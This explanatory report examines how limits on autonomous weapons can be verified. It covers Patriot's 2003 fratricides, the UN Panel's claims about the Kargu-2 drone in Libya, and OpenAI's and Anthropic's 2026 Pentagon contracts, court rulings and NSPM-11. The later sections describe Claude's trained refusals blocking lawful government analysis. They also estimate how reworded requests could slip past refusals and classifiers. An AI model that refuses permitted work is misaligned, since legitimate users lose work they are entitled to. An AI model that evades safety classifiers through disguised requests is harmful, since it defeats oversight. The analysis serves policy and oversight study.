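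Patriot's success rate depends on which events are counted. The Army claimed nine intercepts out of nine missiles engaged, and the Defense Science Board considered eight of them successes and the ninth probable. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), the analyst Victoria Samson objected that an Army command's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches. Hawley counted 11 American engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. These figures are compatible, but a reader who saw only "nine out of nine" would not learn that Patriot had killed three allied airmen.

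Officials also had to correct a simpler claim, made by a military spokesperson in March 2003, that every Patriot fired so far had been the new PAC-3 model. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports later figures showing that the older PAC-2 had made most of the intercepts.

### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley thought the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. The batteries did not fire again in that campaign, and no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

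The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The U.S. Defense Science Board called for more operator control over Patriot. The Army announced in December 2004 that it had added satellite radios at battalion level and improved the software that classified tracks. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classification.

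In 2006 the Army tested a software version meant to fix many of the problems from Iraq, while Hawley's team watched. Simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to units mostly left out the problems with crew performance and training. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced situations they hadn't trained for.

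## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya: investigators without access to the system

UN investigators reported in March 2021 that small Turkish drones had pursued retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020. They had no help comparable to what the British inquiry into the lost Tornado got from the army whose missile hit it. The investigators hadn't established that the drones attacked people on their own, but by June news outlets were reporting in headlines that this had happened for the first time.

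The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter made by STM, a Turkish state-owned company. It weighs about 7 kilograms and can fly for half an hour. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits over an area for a target, then dives at it and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using a camera and image-recognition software.

### What the UN Panel wrote

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) investigates arms embargo breaches for the Security Council. Its 548-page report describes how the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar. Only two paragraphs deal with autonomous weapons. In the first, the Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It added that these weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity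 between the operator and the munition".

This wording doesn't show that a drone attacked without an operator's control, because a drone that doesn't require a radio link may still have one, and the operator may be using it. The word "or" also leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a larger drone with a remote pilot made any particular attack. The passage gives no date, place or target for a single Kargu-2 attack, and it doesn't name anyone who died in one. WRVO (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the Panel never clearly stated that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone.

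In the second paragraph, the Panel uses "significant casualties" to describe what a combination of armed drones and autonomous weapons did to the Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems of Haftar's forces. The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?* applied the phrase to Haftar's forces in general. The Kargu-2 may have had little to do with these losses. The Panel's list of weapons sent to the government side also includes a Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that finds air-defence systems by their radar signals. A Harpy seems better suited than a small quadcopter to destroying a Pantsir, at least while the Pantsir's radar is on. The Panel didn't specify which weapon destroyed which system.

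### What evidence the Panel had

A footnote lists the sources for this part of the Panel's report: confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses of the war, social media commentary and the Panel's own analysis. The list includes no flight logs, control station or software. The Panel cites a one-page infographic for the drone's presence in Libya. The Panel gives 27 May 2020 as the date it identified the Kargu-2, and it held Turkey responsible for the transfer. Turkey gave no detailed answers to the Panel's questions about arms supplies.

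The Panel's job was to establish who had broken the embargo. Sending a Kargu-2 to Libya broke it whether or not an operator chose the targets, so the Panel didn't need to prove that the drone had attacked by itself. That may be why the report covers such a striking claim so briefly.

The Panel could be very thorough when it had to prove a delivery. In January 2020 the cargo ship *Bana* left Turkey, supposedly for Tunisia, and switched off its tracking signal for more than two and a half days. The Panel treated a gap like this only as a reason to look further. It then obtained a fuel receipt from Tripoli, the crew's photographs of howitzers and anti-aircraft guns on board, and testimony from three crew members, who described loading the weapons in Turkey and unloading them in Tripoli.

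The testimony was available because the ship went on to Genoa, where the Italian authorities seized it and arrested the captain. The Panel reported no similar access to a Kargu-2 crew or its equipment.

### STM's advertising and its denial

STM had advertised the Kargu-2 as having "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" and being able to respond to a "vehicle, person etc.", as The Verge quoted it. One demonstration video appears to show the drone homing in on a mannequin in a group. According to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, STM also said that the drone used object classification to select and engage targets, and that 20 could work together. But other STM commercials show an operator selecting the target and starting the attack, so the drone only has to steer the dive.

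After the UN report attracted attention, STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied that the drone used autonomous technology to attack targets. According to The EurAsian Times, he told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel at any time before the drone strikes. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* mixes two different denials. Its headline is about what the drone can do, but the article begins with STM denying that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya.

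In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official Ismail Demir acknowledged that Turkey could field the capability "technologically", but said that its forces never attacked a target they hadn't fully identified. He was describing the procedures of the Turkish Armed Forces. The UN Panel had described weapons supporting Libyan government forces, with Turkish advisers present, and didn't specify who operated the Kargu-2s. If Libyan crews did, Demir's assurance may not have covered them.

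Guleryuz's statement about the button is ambiguous in the same way as the word "select" in the Pentagon's old policy. Pressing the button could mean choosing a person on the screen, or it could mean starting a search in which the software chooses. His other claim, that the operator can always cancel, is easier to test. Cancelling requires a working radio link, so a tester could start an attack, cut the link and see whether the drone continues. If it does, the claim is false for that version. The drone that the Panel described would fail this test because it needs no link to attack.

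*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the advertising about as much credence as a malign actor's denials. A company benefits from exaggerating its drones' autonomy when selling them and from playing it down when accused. The advertising does show that STM wanted buyers to believe its software could recognise people, even before the controversy began. That is a good reason to test the drone, but it isn't evidence of which software the drones in Libya carried or how their crews used it.

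### How outside experts read the report

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. He also thought it strongly implied that autonomous drones had killed people, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. But he said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that although the weapon could attack people autonomously, outsiders didn't know whether it had.

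Jack McDonald, who lectures on war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical. He told The Verge that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which made it harder to attribute deaths to any one weapon. McDonald's reading is closer to the text. Live Science cites the phrase "significant casualties" as an example of the basis for Kallenborn's inference about deaths, but that phrase concerned the air-defence systems and didn't single out the Kargu-2.

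Some of the disagreement was over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations saw nothing new in the event except the UN's description of the drones as lethal autonomous weapons, because armies had used loitering munitions for some time. UNIDIR thought the drones could probably pick out moving objects, and possibly tell people from cars, but couldn't set priorities or apply the laws of war. It placed them in a grey zone between automatic and autonomous, and added that programming the mission was itself a form of human control. The Pentagon's definition is less demanding and would cover a drone that chose its own targets, however crudely.

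Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law writing for the Lieber Institute, thought the debate about the first robot killing was misguided. He argued that a commander can lawfully use a drone that attacks without supervision if the commander confines it to an area where no civilians are expected. He was more concerned about whether the drone could recognise soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, which matters when the targets are retreating. A soldier with internal injuries may look the same on camera as a healthy one.

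Nasu's questions need different evidence. Witnesses and satellite images can help show where an attack took place and whether civilians were nearby, even if nobody learns who chose the target. But they can't show whether Guleryuz's account of the button is true.

### Why wreckage rarely settles the question

Wreckage is good evidence of what a weapon was and sometimes of where it came from. Based on images of wreckage, the UN Panel reported more than 80% confidence in one entry in its list of transfers, apparently for Turkey's larger Anka drone. Serial numbers and components can lead investigators to a factory or supplier.

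The mode of attack is different because it depends on the software and what the operator did. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. Knowing that the drone had lost its radio link wouldn't establish which mode was used either, as the four possible cases show.

| Who chose the target | Link working at impact | Link lost before impact |
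| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator | The operator watches the dive and can cancel it | The drone follows the chosen target by camera |
| The software | The operator can cancel but lets the attack go ahead | Nobody can stop the attack |

All four cases could leave the same fragments and crater. Jamming or a hill can break the link between operator and drone after the operator has chosen the target, so a lost link doesn't show that the drone chose it. Even if the link held throughout, the operator may only have watched.

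In terms of probability, evidence helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{software} \mid E)}{P(\text{operator} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{software})}{P(\text{operator})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{software})}{P(E \mid \text{operator})}$$

Here "software" means that the software chose the target, "operator" means that the operator did, and $E$ is the evidence. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the software chose. A burnt camera and processor are equally likely whichever one chose, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4, even after ten more wrecks of the same kind.

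If investigators find a drone in better condition, with its processor and software intact, they can run the software on test images and see whether it recognises people. They would then know what that drone could do, but not whether its crew had used the function or whether a drone that exploded a month earlier carried the same version. The best-preserved drones are also likely to be those that crashed, ran out of power or failed to explode, and these may never have chosen a target. UNIDIR warned that even examining a weapon's insides won't always give a clear picture of what it can do.

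### Which finds would help

| Find | What it could show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drone's memory | Mode, software version, commands received, last images | The explosion may destroy it, or encryption may lock it |
| Radio recordings | Whether the drone and the operator exchanged signals up to impact | The receiver may have missed signals, and encryption hides their content |
| The ground station | The mission plan, what the operator saw and which buttons they pressed | Its owner can wipe or alter it |
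| Operators' testimony | Orders, training and what the operator intended | Operators may lie to protect themselves or their superiors |

The drone's memory could change the odds a great deal. Suppose investigators recover it and find no command from the operator selecting a target. Such a command is always missing when the software chooses, and suppose it is also missing in 5% of cases when the operator chooses, because the drone sometimes fails to store it. The last fraction in the formula is then $1/0.05 = 20$, and the odds that the software chose the target rise from 1:4 to 5:1, a probability of about 83%. The 5% would have to come from tests of the same software version, so investigators would still need access to a working system.

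Radio recordings are more useful when investigators can compare them with recordings of the same model under test. A burst of signals just before the dive might be a command to attack or routine traffic, and investigators would have to compare the patterns to tell which. They would also need to know when and where the attack took place, and the Panel's passage on the Kargu-2 gives neither.

It would help to ask operators what they knew before the explosion. Anews explained that someone who uses an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, when or where. An operator who can describe the vehicle and the moment of choosing it probably did choose it, especially if the ground station has a matching image. One who remembers only launching the drone towards a road probably left the choice to the software. Investigators would have to question each crew member separately, before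 the crew had seen the images.

Those who obtain a captured weapon may not want to share what they learn from it. When government forces took the Watiyah air base in May 2020, they captured one of Haftar's Pantsir systems relatively intact. After negotiations with the armed group that held it, the system went to an airport in Tripoli under Turkish protection. The United States then acquired it through a programme for studying foreign weapons and took it out of Libya. The Panel gave the United States an opportunity to respond in July 2020, but the reply came more than six months later and contained no relevant information.

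## OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on military use

The UN investigators in Libya had neither the Kargu-2's software nor its crews' orders. Far more is public about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both supplied the Pentagon, because one published part of its contract and the other sued.

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired the same day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March the Pentagon designated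 the company a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin later ruled for Anthropic in the court's order.

OpenAI and Anthropic make large language models, general-purpose programs that can summarise an intercepted message, write code or send commands to other software. A model becomes part of a weapon only if the customer connects it to one. A limit on its use therefore mostly concerns what the Pentagon does on its own classified networks.

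### The weapons clause and OpenAI's summary of it

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" for the company's military work. The one about weapons is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." OpenAI also quotes the contract language meant to put this red line into effect, but that language is much narrower.

| Words in the contract | Effect |
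| --- | --- |
| "all lawful purposes" | The Pentagon may do anything lawful that the rest of the contract doesn't exclude |
| "independently direct" | A model that proposes targets for a person to approve probably falls outside the ban |
| "autonomous weapons" | The published excerpt doesn't define the term |
| "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | The ban applies only if some other rule already requires a human |
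| "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" | The weapon has to work as intended, whoever or whatever chooses the targets |

The condition about human control narrows the clause most. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the law of war explicitly requires a person to confirm each target. Rules of engagement may require it, but it's unclear from the excerpt whether a commander's orders count as "Department policy". If they don't, the ban may apply in few cases.

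The clause still gives OpenAI grounds to act if it finds out that a unit let the model direct a weapon in violation of Pentagon policy. Such use would breach the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI as well as the Pentagon's own rules.

The earlier example of twenty munitions searching a valley for rocket launchers shows how far the clause and the summary differ. Suppose senior officials have approved the munitions for autonomous use, and no order for this operation requires anyone to confirm targets. Each munition sends pictures by radio to OpenAI's model, which runs in a data centre. The model compares the pictures, picks out the launchers and assigns a munition to each one, without anyone approving the individual targets. Simple software on board each munition then steers its dive.

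This violates the limit stated in the summary, because OpenAI's technology has directed autonomous weapons, but it complies with the clause, because no law, regulation or policy required human control. Even if a policy did require human control, the Pentagon could argue that the model isn't directing the weapons "independently" because an officer clicks "approve all" every half hour.

OpenAI nevertheless says flatly that the deal will not let the Pentagon use its models to power autonomous weapons. It bases this claim on the clause, existing law and policy, and several safeguards outside the clause.

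### What the safeguards would stop

OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, on remote servers. It rules out edge deployment, in which a device such as a drone runs the model itself, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need edge deployment. That is true of a weapon that has to work without a radio link, like the drone that the UN Panel described in Libya. But the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by whether an operator has to intervene, regardless of where the computer is.

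In the valley, the cloud model only has to choose the targets. If it takes 5 seconds to answer, a munition flying at 30 metres per second covers

$$30 \times 5 = 150 \text{ metres}$$

in the meantime. That delay would prevent the model from steering the final dive, but it hardly matters when the target is a parked launcher. The practical protection is that an enemy can jam the link, so armed forces have a good reason not to build a weapon that depends on a distant server.

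Cloud deployment also changes where the evidence is. If a drone carried the model, anyone who captured the drone intact might find it, and finding it once would prove that the cloud-only promise had failed. If the model runs in a data centre, the wreckage contains a radio and some guidance software, and the record of who chose the target is on a classified server. The developer may then see more than it would if the model ran on the drone, but a UN investigator would see less.

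The safety stack consists of the filters, classifiers and monitoring that OpenAI runs around the model. A classifier is a program that scores requests or answers for signs of a forbidden use. It might easily catch a request to "attack these people", but it would have more trouble with a request to find the rocket launchers in twelve photographs and return their coordinates, because an analyst writing a report could send the same request. The classifier would need information about where the answer goes to distinguish targeting from report writing.

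It is also unclear which limit the classifiers enforce. OpenAI says that its safety stack includes its red lines and that it keeps "full discretion" over the stack. If the classifiers enforce the summary, they should block the model from assigning the munitions. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the model for all lawful purposes, and this purpose is lawful in the example, so the Pentagon could complain that OpenAI was withholding something it had agreed to supply. If they enforce only the clause, they should let the attack proceed. The published excerpt doesn't settle whether the summary or the clause prevails.

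OpenAI will also have engineers with security clearances working alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It says the researchers will help improve the systems over time. It doesn't claim that its staff will approve each use, which is what "in the loop" would suggest for a weapon. The staff may well notice a misuse that a classifier misses. But like the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA, they would have to report it to an employer with a commercial interest in the matter, and secrecy rules would normally stop them from telling the public.

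OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violates the terms, "as with any contract". To do so, it would have to discover the violation, which would have to be of the contract itself, not just the summary. The valley attack would not give it grounds to terminate. The threat of termination can deter a breach, and termination can prevent further ones, but it can't stop the first because it comes afterward.

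As its last safeguard, OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a looser rule in future wouldn't loosen the limit. The excerpt only partly supports this. The sentence about testing gives the date of Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023, but the condition about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. Another part of the contract may fix the date for both, but only someone with the full text can check. The date matters because Trump has since ordered an update of the directive. A fixed date would make no difference to the valley attack, because the 2023 version already allows such weapons.

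### Who can verify the red lines

OpenAI writes that its deployment architecture will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. This independence from the Pentagon has some value because OpenAI wouldn't have to rely on its customer's word. But OpenAI built the model, runs the safety stack and earns money from the contract, so it isn't an outside verifier. Its post doesn't mention any independent reviewer, although such reviewers have examined AI developers in other contexts.

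A third party can see the contract excerpt and OpenAI's answers to common questions, but not the rest of the contract, the classifiers' rules, the number of requests they block or what happens after they raise an alert. Like the robot makers' pledge, OpenAI's assurance would fall below the lowest grade of proof in Europe's drone rules, because nothing in the post lets an outsider demand the evidence.

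OpenAI's claim would be easier to assess if the company published how many requests its classifiers flagged and how many of those its staff confirmed as violations. It would also help to know whether the classifiers had passed a test with disguised targeting requests. The Pentagon might object that the counts would reveal how it uses the models, though yearly totals would reveal little.

### Objections and the March amendment

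Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attacked the deal in an internal memo obtained by the news site The Information. Lin's order records that he called the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". Amodei was writing about a rival, hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with Anthropic, but his objection is serious because the classifiers may be unable to recognise the forbidden use and the contract may not allow OpenAI to block it.

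OpenAI replies that its layers of protection are stronger than the usage policies other companies mainly rely on, including the terms in Anthropic's original contract. It says its red lines are "more enforceable" because of its cloud-only deployment, safety stack and cleared staff. When Anthropic publicly doubted that the contract terms the Pentagon was offering would uphold the limit on autonomous weapons, OpenAI repeated that such weapons need edge deployment. That reply depends on a narrower definition of an autonomous weapon than the Pentagon's.

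OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the contract within days. On 2 March OpenAI published new language barring the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

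The amendment did not change the weapons clause. The new surveillance language names a forbidden use directly, although words like "intentionally" and "deliberate" are still open to interpretation. A similar weapons clause could have barred the Pentagon from using the system to select or attack targets without a person's approval of each one. OpenAI's post showed no further change by mid-June.

### What Anthropic could see and control

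Anthropic limited military use through a contract term and the model's training. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lin's account of the facts doesn't define "lethal autonomous warfare". It is unclear whether a Patriot battery in automatic mode would count, so the phrase would need a more precise definition before anyone could test the limit.

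Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare. In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

The court papers are most useful on what happens after delivery. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described this in a sworn declaration, which Lin's order cites at length:

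- Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and its role in deployment ends there.
- It can't see the Pentagon's prompts, meaning the requests that users type or that software sends.
- It can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and the model doesn't change on its own.
- To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone approves it for use.

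Claude Gov has a monitoring program that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't intervene. Lin concluded that the usage policy was a "purely contractual limit" that the company couldn't enforce by technical means.

A company executive has an interest in saying that his company can't interfere with military systems, so the declaration needs support from elsewhere. The Pentagon provides some, because it had claimed the opposite and then gave no evidence. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. By August the government's lawyers had backed away from the idea of a secret way in, and they also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in their own argument.

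| | Anthropic, with Claude Gov | OpenAI, by its own account | The public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pentagon's prompts | Can't see them | Runs classifiers, but doesn't state who can read the prompts | Can't see them |
| Signs of a forbidden use | Can't read the risk scores | Can look for them with its classifiers | Can't see them |
| Control after deployment | None | Can update the classifiers | None |
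| The contract | Full text | Full text | Excerpts |

The comparison supports OpenAI's criticism of limits that exist only in a usage policy. If a unit had connected Claude Gov to a weapon, Anthropic would have had no technical way to find out. Cloud deployment alone also proves little about what a developer can see, since Claude Gov ran on cloud providers' servers that Anthropic didn't operate. OpenAI's claim depends on OpenAI itself running the safety stack inside a classified network, and no court has had to examine whether it does.

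### Refusals that came from training

The other part of Anthropic's limit is trained into the model, so it doesn't depend on anyone monitoring how the model is used. A model trained to refuse some requests keeps refusing them on a network that its developer can't reach.

On 25 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the majority cited as a reason restrictions in Claude that had prevented it from performing tasks for government users. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes refusals of some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. PJ Media is a partisan outlet that supports the ruling's outcome, so it would be safer to check its list against the court's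 own text.

None of those tasks is autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. The refusals show that training can block government work, but they don't show that Anthropic had trained its two contractual limits into Claude Gov. They look more like side effects of general safety training, in which a model learns to avoid violent material and also avoids an analyst's report about it. Lin described a similar case from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

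This also helps reconcile the two courts' descriptions. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its usage policy after delivering the model, while the D.C. Circuit was concerned with what Anthropic could put into the model before delivery.

A trained refusal is a tendency, and it will have a failure rate in both directions. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests to choose targets for a weapon, and a user rewords the request ten times. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

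$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Now suppose the model wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests, and a mission needs twenty of them. The chance that at least one step fails is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one wording often refuses similar ones. But the example shows how a trained limit can be too weak to stop a determined user and still strict enough to disrupt lawful work. Such a limit also has the same problem as a classifier, since the model's input may not show that its answer will go to a weapon.

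Anyone with access to Claude Gov could measure both rates by sending it a few thousand requests, some of them disguised, and counting the refusals. By the calculation used for weapons trials, 3,000 legitimate requests without a refusal would support a wrongful refusal rate below 1 in 1,000. The test would cost far less than 3,000 hours of flight, but the result would cover only the kinds of request the testers thought of. The Pentagon can run such a test, but an outside verifier would need its permission.

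### The Pentagon's fear that a system will fail in use

The Pentagon argues that a commander must know a system will work before relying on it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, accepted that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

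A meeting on 4 December 2025 added to the Pentagon's distrust. Michael stated in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said there that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A Patriot crew with only seconds to decide couldn't make such a call. In the order, Lin treated the proposal as an offer to relax the limits in some cases, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Both readings are fair, because the offer would have made the limit more flexible for planned missions but wouldn't have helped in an emergency.

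The other event was a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a military software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael took the comment as a sign that the company might object to lawful missions. But he described the use as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms in his memo, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The record doesn't show exactly what the executive had questioned.

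The fear of a sudden shutdown looks weak given the sworn evidence that Anthropic couldn't access a deployed model. The fear of an unexpected refusal is better founded, because no test covers every situation in combat. But that risk isn't specific to Anthropic, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully interpret. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both limits were in force.

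Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That argument would also apply to OpenAI's full discretion over its safety stack, since OpenAI can update a classifier at any time, and the update could block a request that was previously allowed. A deployed Claude model would have given the same user more stability.

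Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges at the May hearing suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's lack of trust in the supplier, was enough to justify the Pentagon's decision. This unpredictability also supports Anthropic's position. If a model is too unpredictable to trust in a defence system, that is a reason not to let it choose targets without a person.

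### Two rulings under two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and different courts heard the two cases. Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation before her was unlawful. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she found that it covers covert acts, not open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Her decision left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

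The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's supply chain designation by 2 to 1 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". RedState reported that Judge Katsas considered manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain uses, though he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". On this reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic later quoted those words in its petition for a rehearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

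Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her objection matters to anyone who wants limits that outsiders can check. All developers shape their models through training, and a limit that holds without supervision has to come from something the developer built. If building it counts as manipulation, a supplier is legally safer with a limit that exists only on paper, which is the hardest kind to verify.

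Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government had already told the appeals court the two designations were "distinct agency actions". The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the wider bans that Lin struck down remain void.

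Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

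### Court records as evidence

Without the lawsuits, outsiders would probably not know that Anthropic couldn't read Claude Gov's risk scores. The government filed its entire administrative record on the California court's public docket, including months of emails between Amodei and Michael. Unlike a company's blog posts, the witnesses' statements were made under oath, and each side had lawyers looking for mistakes in the other's account.

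The emails also contradicted the public statements in a way that neither side would have volunteered. Those statements suggested that the talks were over, but on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation as a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract that "we are very close here".

However, when a judge calls a fact undisputed, it may only mean that the other side chose not to contest it. The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Anthropic, which they could do without establishing whether anyone had connected Claude to a weapon. The court papers are therefore good evidence of what the contract prohibited and what the company could see, but almost no evidence of whether the Pentagon respected the limit in practice.

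Readers also need to read the rulings themselves, because summaries introduce errors. PJ Media reproduced a passage that named Henderson as the author of the majority opinion, although she dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* omitted "not" from its sentence on her dissent, making her appear to agree that Anthropic met the definition of a supply chain risk.

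Litigation also arises only when the supplier and customer have a dispute. OpenAI and the Pentagon haven't had a comparable public dispute, so outsiders know less about how OpenAI's limit works than about Anthropic's, which the Pentagon rejected.

### The terms for suppliers in NSPM-11

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 2026, set government-wide terms for AI suppliers in national security. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

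Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to one year and must report them in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

Breaking Defense read the memorandum as aimed at Anthropic and described it as ending contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. The text is narrower because it refers to a repeated pattern, and a single refusal to accept a contract term would hardly count as one. The administration has also been less strict in practice. The NSA was using Anthropic's newer model, Claude Mythos, and Breaking Defense saw the memorandum's exceptions as a way to allow this.

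It is unclear whether government approval makes all supplier controls acceptable or only modifications. If it applies to all of them, OpenAI's safety stack can stay as long as the Pentagon has agreed to it. If it applies only to modifications, a classifier that blocks a request may be forbidden even with the Pentagon's consent, because it lets a company prevent use. OpenAI's right to terminate the contract is uncertain for the same reason. Under the interpretation in The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, the memorandum prevents a company from withdrawing a deployed model on its own. OpenAI might still be able to end the contract, but only after a handover period or once a replacement was ready.

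Trained refusals are vulnerable too. The memorandum requires systems to be "steerable", by which it means that their internal behaviour can be shaped towards given objectives. A model that refuses a lawful task regardless of what its users want is hard to reconcile with this requirement, unless the government accepts the refusal as part of the product.

A limit that exists only in a contract fits the memorandum best because it gives the supplier no technical power over the system. But Hegseth had already ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language, which rules out Anthropic's two prohibitions. OpenAI's weapons clause is compatible with both the memorandum and Hegseth's order because it prohibits only uses that other rules already prohibit.

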